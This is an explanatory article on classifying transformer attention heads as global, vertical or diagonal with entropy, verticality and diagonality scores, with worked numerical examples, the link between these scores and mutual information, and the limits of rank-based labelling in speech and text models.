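# Classifying attention heads as global, vertical or diagonal with entropy and distance scores

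## Attention maps and the three common shapes

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many speech models. A transformer processes a sequence of text pieces (tokens) in a language model, or short slices of audio in a speech model. For each position in the sequence, a head assigns weights that determine how much information to draw from every position. These weights form a square table called the attention map. Researchers who plot these maps repeatedly find the same few shapes, including flat maps, maps with strong vertical stripes, and maps with a bright line along the diagonal. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (Yang, Liu and Lee, 2020) uses numerical scores to classify heads in speech models by these shapes as global, vertical or diagonal.

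### From queries and keys to a map

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula at its centre. Each position enters a head as a vector, a list of numbers. The head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what a position is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value the content it passes on. With all queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, the whole operation is

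softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In an input of four positions, the head computes the weights for position 3 by first taking the dot product of that position's query with each of the four keys. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and a large result means a good match. If the vectors have four numbers each and the results are 0, 3.58, 1.39 and 0, dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 1.79, 0.69 and 0. (Without this division, long vectors would produce very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall training.) The softmax function then raises e to each score, which gives about 1, 6, 2 and 1, and divides each result by the sum, 10. The weights for position 3 are therefore 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

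The same steps for the other positions might give this map:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Query 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Query 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Query 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each row shows how much weight one position gives to every position, and each column shows how much weight one position receives. Every row sums to 1, but columns don't have to. Here column 2 sums to 1.6 and column 3 to 0.6, so if all values were equal, position 2 would contribute far more to the head's output than position 3.

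The head then uses the weights in the map to compute a weighted sum of the values for each position. Suppose the four values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Position 3 receives 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 23. In a real model each value is a vector (64 numbers long in the original transformer), and the head applies the same weights to every number in it. Another learned matrix converts the result to the format the rest of the model uses, and the layer adds up the contributions of all its heads.

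### The shapes in their pure form

In a pure global map every position spreads its attention evenly:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Query 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Query 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Query 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the values from before, each position receives the plain average, 25. A pure vertical map puts all the weight in one column, and each position receives that column's value, 20:

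| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a pure diagonal map each position looks only at itself and gets its own value back, so the outputs are 10, 20, 30 and 40:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
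| Query 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Query 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The global and vertical maps look different on a plot, but each has identical rows, so the head sends the same output to every position. Only the diagonal map lets the output vary by position.

Trained heads are messier, and their diagonals often run beside the main diagonal. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a text model from Google. Most heads put little weight on the current token. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token.

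### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of weights is. For a row with weights p₁ to p_T, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where a weight of zero adds nothing. The row for position 3 above, with weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.23 + 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.09. Entropy is lowest, at 0, when one position has all the weight, and highest, at ln T, when all T positions have equal weight. For this row of four positions, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally weighted positions that would be just as spread out, which for this row is e^1.09, or about 3.

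Clark and colleagues used the average entropy of the rows in a head's attention map to separate focused heads from broad ones. The broadest heads, mostly in BERT's lower layers, typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word. Their output was close to an unordered blend of the whole passage.

Row entropy alone cannot separate all three shapes, because every row has entropy 0 in both the pure vertical map and the pure diagonal map. Telling these two apart requires comparing the rows with each other or measuring how far the weight lies from the diagonal, and the scores of Yang and colleagues do both.

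### Causal masks

BERT and the speech models that Yang and colleagues studied are bidirectional: any position may look at any other, before or after it. Most language models that write text are different. They learn to predict the next token, and a position that could look ahead would simply read off the answer. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns their weights into exact zeros. This rule is the causal mask, and it leaves the upper right triangle of the map empty. A head that is as flat as the mask allows looks like this:

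| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Query 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row has entropy 0 in every head, and the entropy of row i is at most ln i. The first column also holds 52% of all the weight, even though each row spreads its weight evenly. A flat head in a causal model therefore looks somewhat vertical, so applying the three types from speech models to language models requires care.

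### Frames and phonemes

Speech doesn't come in ready-made units as text does, so a speech model cuts a recording into frames, slices that often last 10 to 20 milliseconds, and treats each frame as one position. At 10 milliseconds per frame, ten seconds of speech make 1,000 positions and an attention map with a million entries. Phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, last longer than a frame. Rehman, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *CUPE*, found that phonemes averaged about 80 milliseconds across the multilingual recordings they used. Frames in their model last 13.1 milliseconds, so an average phoneme covers about six frames.

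A text head that attends one position back reaches a different word or piece of a word, while a speech head that does the same usually stays within the same sound. If all the frames of a phoneme attend to one another and to little else, the diagonal thickens into a chain of squares, called a block-diagonal map. With two phonemes of two frames each, rows 1 and 2 would each be 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, and rows 3 and 4 would each be 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5.

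Some information does cross these borders. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, recovered properties of the previous and next sounds from a single frame in the middle of a sound. In WavLM, which gave the clearest result, the frame held almost no information about sounds two steps away.

### Sorting maps by eye

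The catalogue behind much of this vocabulary comes from work on text. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked through BERT's maps and, like an earlier blog post, found a small set of patterns that recurred across heads. They named five:

| Pattern | Reading by Kovaleva and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Vertical | Attention to special tokens that BERT adds at the start of the input and at the end of each text |
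| Diagonal | Attention to the previous or next token |
| Vertical + diagonal | A mix of both |
| Block | Attention within one sentence, in tasks with two sentences |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed structure, varies with the input |

Kovaleva and colleagues hand-labelled about 400 attention maps from BERT models with extra training on language-understanding tasks such as spotting paraphrases. They then trained an image classifier, an eight-layer convolutional network, to imitate the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the annotated maps (1 would be perfect), and they used it to label maps from up to 1,000 examples per task. Between 32% and 61% of the maps were heterogeneous, depending on the task. They took that share as an upper limit on the heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

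The vertical stripes fell almost exclusively on the special tokens, although the researchers had expected some to fall on meaningful words such as nouns, verbs or negations. Heads that seemed to link verbs to their subjects had diagonal maps. Because English tends to put verbs and their subjects side by side, the researchers could not tell whether these heads were responding to grammar or only to adjacency.

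A vertical stripe can also obscure a head's function. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. In this head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator token, so the map of a sentence with few objects would be mostly one vertical stripe. Someone sorting maps by eye would then group the head with heads that don't link objects to verbs. Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply.

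Hand labelling does not scale well, and in 2020 two groups replaced it. *How Far Does BERT Look At*, by Guan, Leng and colleagues, described each of the 384 heads of the larger BERT model by how much attention went to special tokens and punctuation and how much to each of 16 bands of distance. A standard clustering algorithm then split the heads into dense (flat), diagonal, vertical, and a mix of dense and vertical. Yang and colleagues worked on speech and used their three scores to give each head the type on which it ranks highest. They cite Kovaleva and colleagues among several studies of BERT but do not say that their types come from there, and the two lists do not match. Yang and colleagues have no mixed class. Kovaleva and colleagues have no flat class, and their heterogeneous class is not equivalent to one because its maps can have sharp peaks that move with the input.

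Special tokens do not explain the vertical lines in speech models. In *Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization*, Chen and Asgari (2021) applied the BERT categories by eye to wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. Its input contains no special tokens, yet they saw vertical lines in six of its twelve layers.

### Pruning

Researchers usually test whether a model needs its vertical or diagonal heads by pruning, also known as ablation. They switch heads off and measure how the model's performance changes. Yang and colleagues set all of a head's attention weights to 0, so that it contributes nothing. Kovaleva and colleagues set every weight to 1/L, where L is the input length, so that the head outputs the average of all values. Switching off some single heads this way improved BERT's scores, by up to 1.2 points on one paraphrase task.

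The choice between the two methods can reverse a conclusion. Guan and colleagues tried both on a question-answering test where the intact model scored 82.85%:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy, weights set to 0 | Accuracy, weights set to 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense and vertical | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | 81.42 | 53.17 |

Silencing the vertical heads barely affects performance (middle column), but flattening them lowers it by almost 30 points (right-hand column). This is probably because these heads attend to tokens that carry little information, so silencing them removes little, while flattening them adds an average of the whole passage to every position. The diagonal heads appear vital on both tests, but the comparison is not quite even because Guan and colleagues removed each group all at once, and the diagonal group has about 98 heads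 while the vertical group has about 51.

### What the map leaves out

If only the value at position 2 changes in the four-position example, from 20 to 0, the output at position 3 drops from 23 to 11 but the attention map stays the same. The map shows only where a head moves information from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is separable from what the head reads there and how it writes the result.

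Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested how misleading the attention map can be on its own. They scored each token by multiplying its attention weight by the relative size of its value vector and by how well that vector lines up with the layer's output. Then, in four language models of seven to eight billion parameters, they deleted the tokens that different measures ranked as important. Raw attention weights were the worst predictor of which deletions would hurt the model, and the full product was the best. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads with a strong column on the first token drew very little of their output from it. But they also found that the first token's value vector points against those of the other tokens and reduces what they add.

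*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a case in which the attention map hardly mattered. The paper traces how an early layer of a language model helps to assemble words that are split into several pieces. It uses patching, which means copying one internal quantity from one run of the model into another and observing the outcome. Three heads accounted for most of the layer's effect, which ran almost entirely through the value vectors at one position. Swapping the attention patterns changed almost nothing.

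In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found preliminary evidence that where a model moves information and what it moves are coupled in practice, so an attention map may hint at more of a head's function than a clean split between the two would suggest. They see explaining why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. It is still unclear how much a global, vertical or diagonal shape reveals about a head's function, and what else one has to measure to learn the rest.

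## Three scores for flatness, columns and nearness to the diagonal

Yang and colleagues compute three numbers for every head. Globalness, G, is high when attention is flat. Verticality, V, is high when all positions attend to the same few columns. Diagonality, D, is high when attention stays near the query position. All three depend only on the attention map, not on the value vectors.

### The formulas

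Let T be the length of the input, A[q, k] the weight that query position q gives to key position k, and A[q] the whole of row q. H stands for the entropy of a row of weights, and every sum runs from 1 to T. For a single map, the scores are

G = (1/T) Σ_q H(A[q])

V = −H( (1/T) Σ_q A[q] )

D = −(1/T²) Σ_q Σ_k |q − k| · A[q, k]

A head produces a different map for each recording, so Yang and colleagues calculate the scores for each recording and average them over a collection of speech.

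G is the average entropy of the T rows. Averaging the rows column by column gives a single row with each position's share of all the attention. V is minus the entropy of that row, so it rises as attention gathers in fewer columns.

In D, |q − k| is the number of steps between two positions. Multiplying each weight in a row by its distance and adding up the products gives the average distance at which that position looks. One factor of 1/T averages this over the rows, and the other turns it into a fraction of the input's length. The minus sign makes D highest, at 0, when every position looks only at itself. (Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, print D without the sum over q. This is probably a slip, because the values they report are far too large for that version.)

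Here is the four-position map from the previous section again, with the entropy and average distance of each row:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Entropy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| Query 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.6 |
| Query 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.9 |
| Query 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.19 | 1.2 |
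| Average row | 0.275 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 1.31 | |

The four row entropies average 1.11, so G = 1.11. The average row has an entropy of 1.31, so V = −1.31. The four distances average 0.825 steps, and dividing by the sequence length of 4 and changing the sign gives D = −0.21.

### Why the order of operations matters

G averages the entropies of the rows, while V averages the rows first, then takes the entropy and negates it. If an input has two positions that each attend only to themselves, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each row has entropy 0, so G is 0. The average row is (0.5, 0.5), which has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so V is −0.69. Averaging the rows before taking the entropy for G would make this head look completely flat, even though each position attends to only one position.

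Averaging attention maps before taking the entropy is a similar mistake, and it is easy to make in code. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn that averaging over a batch of inputs first systematically overestimates the entropy. Averaging over heads has the same effect. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) average all the heads in a layer of a language model and then take the entropy for each token. If each head attended sharply to a different place, the layer would still look diffuse. The entropies they report describe a layer's combined attention and can't be used as the G of its heads.

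The order of averaging and scoring also matters across recordings. Suppose a head always attends to a pause, which falls at frame 120 in one recording and frame 30 in another. Each map has a single strong column, so both V scores and their average are close to 0. If the maps were the same size and we averaged them before computing V, the averaged map would have two weaker columns. With hundreds of recordings, the columns would blur into a nearly flat map.

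### Scores of the ideal heads

In a flat head, every row has the maximum entropy, ln T, and so does the average row. This gives G = ln T and V = −ln T. D depends on the average distance between all pairs of positions. With four positions, the map has four cells at distance 0, six at distance 1, four at distance 2 and two at distance 3, for a total distance of 20. Each cell has a weight of 1/4, so the weighted sum is 5. Dividing by T² = 16 and changing the sign gives D = −0.3125. For any length T, the distances add up to T(T² − 1)/3, so D = −(T² − 1)/(3T²). This is close to −1/3 for long inputs, because two points chosen at random on a line segment are on average a third of its length apart.

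The pure diagonal head, also called the identity, has a single 1 in each row, so G = 0. Each column receives one unit of attention, so the average row is even and V = −ln T, the same as for the flat head. All attention is at distance 0 from the diagonal, so D = 0.

If every position puts all its attention on the same column, each row has entropy 0 and so does the average row, so G and V are both 0. D depends on where the column is. The average distance is about half the input length if the column is at the edge and about a quarter if it is in the centre.

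| Head | G | V | D | G, V and D for T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | ln T | −ln T | −(T² − 1)/(3T²), near −1/3 | 1.39, −1.39, −0.3125 |
| Identity | 0 | −ln T | 0 | 0, −1.39, 0 |
| One column, at the edge | 0 | 0 | −(T − 1)/(2T), near −1/2 | 0, 0, −0.375 |
| One column, in the centre | 0 | 0 | about −1/4 | 0, 0, −0.25 |

Trained heads can only approach most of these values, since softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0.

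These heads also mark the ends of the ranges for G, which runs from 0 to ln T, and V, which runs from −ln T to 0. D is lowest when every position attends to whichever end of the input is farther away, which gives −0.625 for T = 4 and close to −3/4 for long inputs. *DEFORMER* (Xie and Hansen, 2022) applies the three scores to two speech recognisers and gives matching ranges of 0 to 7.48 for G, −7.48 to 0 for V and −0.75 to 0 for D. It doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. A maximum of 7.48 corresponds to about 1,770 positions with natural logarithms and about 180 with base 2, so entropies from different papers are comparable only if the base is the same. A larger G means more spread, but a larger V means fewer columns and a larger D means shorter distances. The paper says that a larger score means more spread on all three measures, which is true only of G.

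The limits of G and V grow with the length of the input, while those of D barely change. This is one reason Yang and colleagues rank heads on each score instead of comparing raw values. A causal mask also changes the ideal values, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see still gives more weight to the first columns.

### What each score leaves out

G is 0 for both the vertical and diagonal ideals, and V is −ln T for both the global and diagonal ideals, so neither score can separate all three types on its own. D picks out the identity, but it doesn't rank the other two types in a fixed order. On a long input, a column scores higher on D than a flat head if it lies between about 21% and 79% of the way through, and lower if it is closer to either end. Ranking heads by D alone would therefore place many vertical heads above global ones just because of where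 their columns fall.

D also depends only on the average distance. In an input of 1,000 frames, a head in which every position attends only to positions exactly 100 frames away has D = −0.1. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the current position and 20% on a position 500 frames away has the same score, even though the first head puts no attention on the current position or its close neighbours.

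A head may stay close to the looking position and still spread its weight over many neighbours, so nearness does not imply sharpness either. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) makes this distinction for image models, where distance measures how far attention reaches and entropy measures how selective it is. An example from speech is the block-diagonal map, where the frames of one phoneme share their attention. With two blocks of two frames, it has G = 0.69, V = −1.39 and D = −0.125. Its D is closer to the identity's than to a flat head's, but its G is halfway between the two.

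G can also be high for a head that ignores some frames. If a head ignores 20 silent frames out of 100 and spreads its attention evenly over the other 80, its G is ln 80 = 4.38, only 5% below the maximum of 4.61. Such small differences can still be useful for ranking heads. Yang and colleagues found heads that neglect particular sounds. Ranking by largest attention weight had mixed these with heads that have no visible pattern, and they credit G with separating the two groups.

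### How G and V fit together

G and V are more informative together than separately. For any bidirectional map, G + V is at most 0, with equality only if all rows are identical. The entropy of a row is the sum of −x ln x over its columns. This function is concave, so its value at the average of several numbers is at least the average of its values at those numbers. Applying this to each column and summing over the columns shows that the entropy of the average row, −V, is at least the average entropy of the rows, G.

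The gap between them, −(G + V), is the mutual information between the looking position and the looked-at position, which measures how much the first reveals about the second. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows directly from their definitions. Suppose we choose a looking position at random, with all T positions equally likely, and then choose a looked-at position using the weights in that row. For someone guessing the looked-at position without knowing the looking position, the uncertainty is the entropy of the average row, −V. If they know the looking position, their uncertainty is on average G.

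The algebra is short. Write Ā[k] for the share of all attention that position k receives, which is entry k of the average row. The mutual information is

I = Σ_q Σ_k (1/T) A[q, k] · ln( A[q, k] / Ā[k] )

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the sum splits into two parts. The part with ln A[q, k] equals −G. In the part with −ln Ā[k], summing over q first turns the weights into Ā[k], which leaves the entropy of the average row, −V. So I = −G − V.

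For the four-position map above, the mutual information is I = 1.31 − 1.11 = 0.20. It is 0 for the flat head and for any single column, since the looking position makes no difference in either. For the identity it is ln T, the maximum, because the looking position determines the looked-at position. For a block-diagonal map with equal blocks, it is the logarithm of the number of blocks, because attention depends only on which block a frame belongs to.

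When I is 0, the head outputs the same vector at every position, as the flat and single-column heads do. When I is above 0, the output can differ between positions, depending on the value vectors.

G and V also divide the maximum entropy into three parts that are never negative:

ln T = G + (ln T + V) + I

G measures how flat the rows are, ln T + V measures how unevenly the columns share the attention, and I measures how much the rows differ. For the example map, these parts are 1.11, 0.08 and 0.20, which add up to 1.39, or ln 4, so the map is about 80% flat by this count. The whole total comes from G for a flat head, from ln T + V for a single column, and from I for the identity. G and V are therefore enough to separate the three ideal types without D.

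Published scores look somewhat different in this light. Xie and Hansen compared a standard speech recogniser, the Conformer, with their own variant, the Deformer, which can shift the points where its convolution layers sample the input:

| Average over heads | G | V | D | −(G + V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer | 4.57 | −6.95 | −0.18 | 2.38 |
| Deformer | 4.82 | −6.97 | −0.19 | 2.15 |

They concluded that the Deformer spreads its attention more widely while keeping its original structure, because V and D changed much less than G relative to their ranges. But the mutual information fell by about a tenth, so the distribution of attention depends somewhat less on the query position. Gopinath and Rodriguez give averages for an English and a Turkish speech model. G and V each differ by about 1.07 between the two models, but the mutual information is 1.36 in both.

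### Heads with one dominant column

Many trained heads put most of their weight on a single column and distribute the rest in some other way. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show that the entropy of such a row splits exactly into two terms:

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) · H(π)

Here s is the weight on the dominant column, and π is the rest of the row, scaled up to sum to 1. H_b(s) is the entropy of a two-way split between s and 1 − s. Once s is above one half, increasing it lowers the total entropy even if the rest of the row keeps the same proportions.

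Three invented heads with 100 positions show how much this can hide:

| Head | G | V | D | −(G + V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on position 1, the rest spread evenly | 1.42 | −1.42 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 80% on position 1, the rest on the current position | 0.50 | −1.41 | −0.40 | 0.91 |
| Even attention within blocks of four neighbours | 1.39 | −4.61 | −0.01 | 3.22 |

The first and third heads have nearly the same G, even though the first attends to every position in the input and the third to only four neighbours. The first and second heads have nearly the same V, although the first mixes in an average of the whole input and the second mixes in the current position. The mutual information separates all three heads.

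Real models show the same effect. Papamichalis and Ruane tracked the fall in attention entropy as language models trained, which researchers often take as a sign that attention is sharpening. The growth of the dominant column accounted for 30% of the fall in a model with 70 million parameters, 95% in one with 1 billion and 79% in one with 1.4 billion. They recommend reporting s and H(π) separately. For a vertical head, this would show how the head spreads its attention outside its main column.

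### Mutual information in image models

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses mutual information to measure how much attention depends on the query patch. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a position. The paper divides the mutual information by the square root of the product of the query positions' entropy and the key positions' entropy. In terms of the scores above, the result is −(G + V) / √(−V · ln T), which is 0 for a flat head and 1 for the identity.

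They reported this alongside the average attention distance for two models, MoCo v3, which learned by matching altered copies of the same image, and SimMIM, which learned by filling in hidden patches. In MoCo's later layers, attention distance was large and mutual information was low, and the heads picked out almost the same object outline for every query patch. SimMIM's attention was more local and depended more on the query patch.

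Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, computed the same mutual information without the division. They removed the token that summarises the whole image and rescaled the rows to sum to 1 again. Vertical stripes gave a mutual information of 0 and diagonals gave high values, so they used it as a proxy for locality, the tendency to attend to nearby patches. On this measure, models trained like MoCo became less local in their deeper layers.

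The formula does not include distance, however. Shuffling the columns of a map changes neither G nor V, so the mutual information stays the same. If each position attends to one other position and no two share a target, the mutual information is ln T however far apart the pairs are. In Park and colleagues' two models, strong dependence on the query patch went together with short distances, which makes mutual information a plausible stand-in for distance in similar models. Confirming that a particular head is local still requires measuring distance.

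### Sharp attention to distant positions

Suppose a recording has four positions with the sounds a, b, a, b, and a head finds the other occurrence of the same sound:

| | Key 1 (a) | Key 2 (b) | Key 3 (a) | Key 4 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 (a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Query 2 (b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Query 3 (a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 4 (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This head has G = 0 and V = −1.39, the lowest possible values of both. Its D is −0.5, lower than that of the flat head or either of the columns. None of the three types describes it, because its attention is sharp, its target depends on the query position, and that target is far away. The identity has the same G and V, so only D distinguishes the two. But columns near the edge and many irregular maps also have a low D, so a low D alone doesn't identify matching. High mutual information together with a low D would be better evidence,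 but it would show only that the head attends to distant positions that depend on the query, not that it matches sounds.

If each position divides its attention evenly between itself and the other occurrence of its sound, G is 0.69, V is −1.39 and D is −0.25. G and V now match those of the block-diagonal map with two blocks, and D matches that of a central column.

Low entropy is therefore no evidence that a head is local. Li and colleagues tested this in a language model solving mathematics problems. They ranked the tokens in each response by attention entropy and compared the lowest fifth with the highest fifth. The low-entropy tokens attended to fewer positions, which could be nearby or distant. When entropy was adjusted for the length of the visible text, the low-entropy tokens sometimes attended to slightly more distant positions than the high-entropy ones. The distance results varied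 with the definition of entropy, but the difference in concentration appeared under every definition tested. The study measured whole layers, but its results agree with the four-position example.

G also barely separates a model's heads when most of them are sharp. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) examined translation models with 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence. At each position, most heads put nearly all their attention on a single position, which could be the one they were attending from. Some of these sharp heads were diagonal and others attended to more distant positions, but all of them would have a G near 0.

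*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) notes that low entropy does not establish whether the attended positions are relevant. Gupta and colleagues found two equally sharp heads in the first layer of their table model, both with an average entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 1 is completely flat. On a simple multiplication task, switching off one of them had about five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer, while switching off the other had almost no effect.

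Matching heads also occur in the speech models that the three types came from. When Yang and colleagues added up attention by phoneme, they found a head that favours frames with the same phoneme as the query frame. They had left diagonal heads out of this analysis because they considered them already interpretable, so this head was labelled either vertical or global, and neither label indicates that it matches sounds.

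## Assigning each head a type by rank

Yang and colleagues compare a head's ranks on the three scores rather than the scores themselves, because the scores "may not have the same numerical scale". G is never negative, while V and D are never positive, so picking the largest score would label every trained head global, even one with a nearly perfect diagonal.

### The rule

1. Compute G, V and D for every head.
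2. Make three lists of all the heads, one for each score, with the highest score first.
3. Give each head the type that belongs to the list where it stands highest.

Six invented heads, with inputs of 100 positions, show how this works:

| Head | G | V | D | Rank on G | Rank on V | Rank on D | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.5 | −4.55 | −0.33 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Global |
| b | 4.2 | −4.3 | −0.32 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Global |
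| c | 1.0 | −1.8 | −0.30 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Vertical |
| d | 2.5 | −3.2 | −0.28 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Vertical |
| e | 1.2 | −4.5 | −0.02 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Diagonal |
| f | 2.0 | −4.58 | −0.05 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Diagonal |

Head f is diagonal because it ranks second on D and only fourth on G, even though its raw G of 2.0 is much larger than its raw D of −0.05. Head d is narrowly vertical, since it ranks second on V and third on both G and D.

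Each label applies to a head, not to a single attention map. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that a head's maps look alike across recordings, at least in terms of the three types. A head could still behave differently on other kinds of input. Anthropic (2026) built an interactive tool, HeadVis, to examine how heads in language models behave across a wide range of data.

Ranks solve the scale problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every G and V by 1.44 but leaves each head's rank unchanged. Any other rescaling that keeps the heads in order does the same, so it doesn't matter that two of the scores are entropies and the third is a fraction of the input's length.

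### What ranks discard

Ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are. Head c has the highest V, −1.8, well above d's −3.2. If c's column faded until its V fell to −3.1, all six heads would keep their ranks and labels.

Ranking heads discards the gaps between their scores, and in real models those gaps carry information. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored a language model's heads on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. For heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, the top three scores were much larger than the rest, which suggests a small, distinct group. For heads that attend to the previous token, the scores fell gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

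The D list ranks every head in the model but doesn't show where the diagonal heads end. When Yang and colleagues switched off heads in order of D, they concluded that the heads after the first 24 were more vertical or global than diagonal.

The rule also has no class for heads that fit none of the types. One example is the matching head from the previous section, in which each position attends sharply to a distant partner. With 100 positions, it has a G near 0, a V near −4.61 and a D of about −0.5. If it were added to the six heads above, it would rank last on all three lists, so its ranks would be tied. If its partners were a little closer, at an average distance of 32.5 positions, it would rank sixth of seven on D and be labeled diagonal.

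Ranking also hides mixed shapes. Gopinath and Rodriguez plotted the maps of their scored heads and found that most fit the three types reasonably well, but a few were in between, such as block-diagonal or vertical-diagonal. Yang and colleagues count block-diagonal maps as diagonal, so the two groups separate the types differently even though they use the same scores.

Some head must rank first in each list, so the rule will assign all three types in almost any model, even one with random weights, where every map is nearly flat and the heads differ only by chance. If the three lists were in unrelated orders, each type would get about a third of the heads. The presence of all three labels is therefore no evidence that a model has three kinds of head. Yang and colleagues' better evidence is the maps themselves, which they plotted and inspected.

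### Labels that depend on the other heads

Because labels depend on rank, adding heads to a model can change another head's label even if that head's attention map stays the same. Suppose the six-head model gains a head with a strong column near the edge of the input, with G = 0.8, V = −1.5 and D = −0.45. Head d drops to third on V and is now third on every list. A second new head, with G = 0.9, V = −2.0 and D = −0.45, pushes d down to fourth on V. Head d can then be global or diagonal but no longer vertical.

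This complicates comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of a speech model called Mockingjay, which differed in whether the training procedure hid three, six or nine consecutive frames at a time. They report that the versions trained with longer hidden stretches had more global heads. They describe "three ranking lists for all heads" but do not say whether each model had its own lists or all three shared them.

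Whether the models' heads are ranked on separate or shared lists affects what the counts mean. Suppose every head in one model is flatter than its counterpart in another, but the heads are in the same order on all three lists. Separate lists would give the two models identical labels. Shared lists would put the flatter model's heads nearer the top on G, so the labels could reflect the difference. But with shared lists, a head's label depends on which other models are in the comparison, and all the models need inputs of the same length because the ranges of G and V widen as inputs get longer.

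Ranking each model's heads in a separate list can still produce different counts for different models, because the counts depend on how the three rankings overlap. But these counts describe the mix of heads relative to the model's own average and don't measure how flat or local its attention is.

### Three diagonal heads of different width

The problem is clearest in a model with only one kind of head. Suppose it has three heads, and in each of them every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and its neighbours, up to 1, 5 or 10 steps away on either side. Positions near the ends of the input have fewer neighbours and divide their attention among those they have. With 100 positions, the scores and ranks are:

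| Reach of the head | G | V | D | Rank on G | Rank on V | Rank on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.09 | −4.605 | −0.007 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 2.36 | −4.603 | −0.027 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 steps | 2.98 | −4.602 | −0.051 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

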